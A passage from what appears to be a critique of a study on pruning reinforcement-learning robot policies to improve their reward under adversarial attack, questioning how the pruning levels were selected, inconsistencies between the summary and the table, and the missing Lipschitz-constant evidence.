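Moderate or even heavy pruning can evidently accompany higher rewards under attack. The size of the gain is less certain, because picking the best of many pruning levels after seeing the results favours levels that scored well by chance. The written summary also gives the best levels as 30–50% for Walker2d and 50–70% for HalfCheetah, which doesn't match the table.

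Pedley and colleagues expect pruning the smallest weights to work best, because it keeps their second term small. But at the sweet spots, random pruning gave a higher average reward under attack on all three robots, at 1.33 to 1.37 times the unpruned level, compared with 1.23 to 1.26 times for pruning the smallest weights. They describe random pruning as the least reliable method overall, because it often ruined performance when there was no attack.

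The weakest training runs are a further reason for caution. On Walker2d, the worst run with the smallest weights removed earned only 0.53 of the unpruned reward under attack, and another pruning method fell to 0.22. It is unclear whether the comparison is with the worst unpruned run or the average one, so part of the shortfall may come from comparing a bad run with a typical one. The experiments report rewards rather than Lipschitz constants, so they don't show whether the more robust networks had smaller constants.
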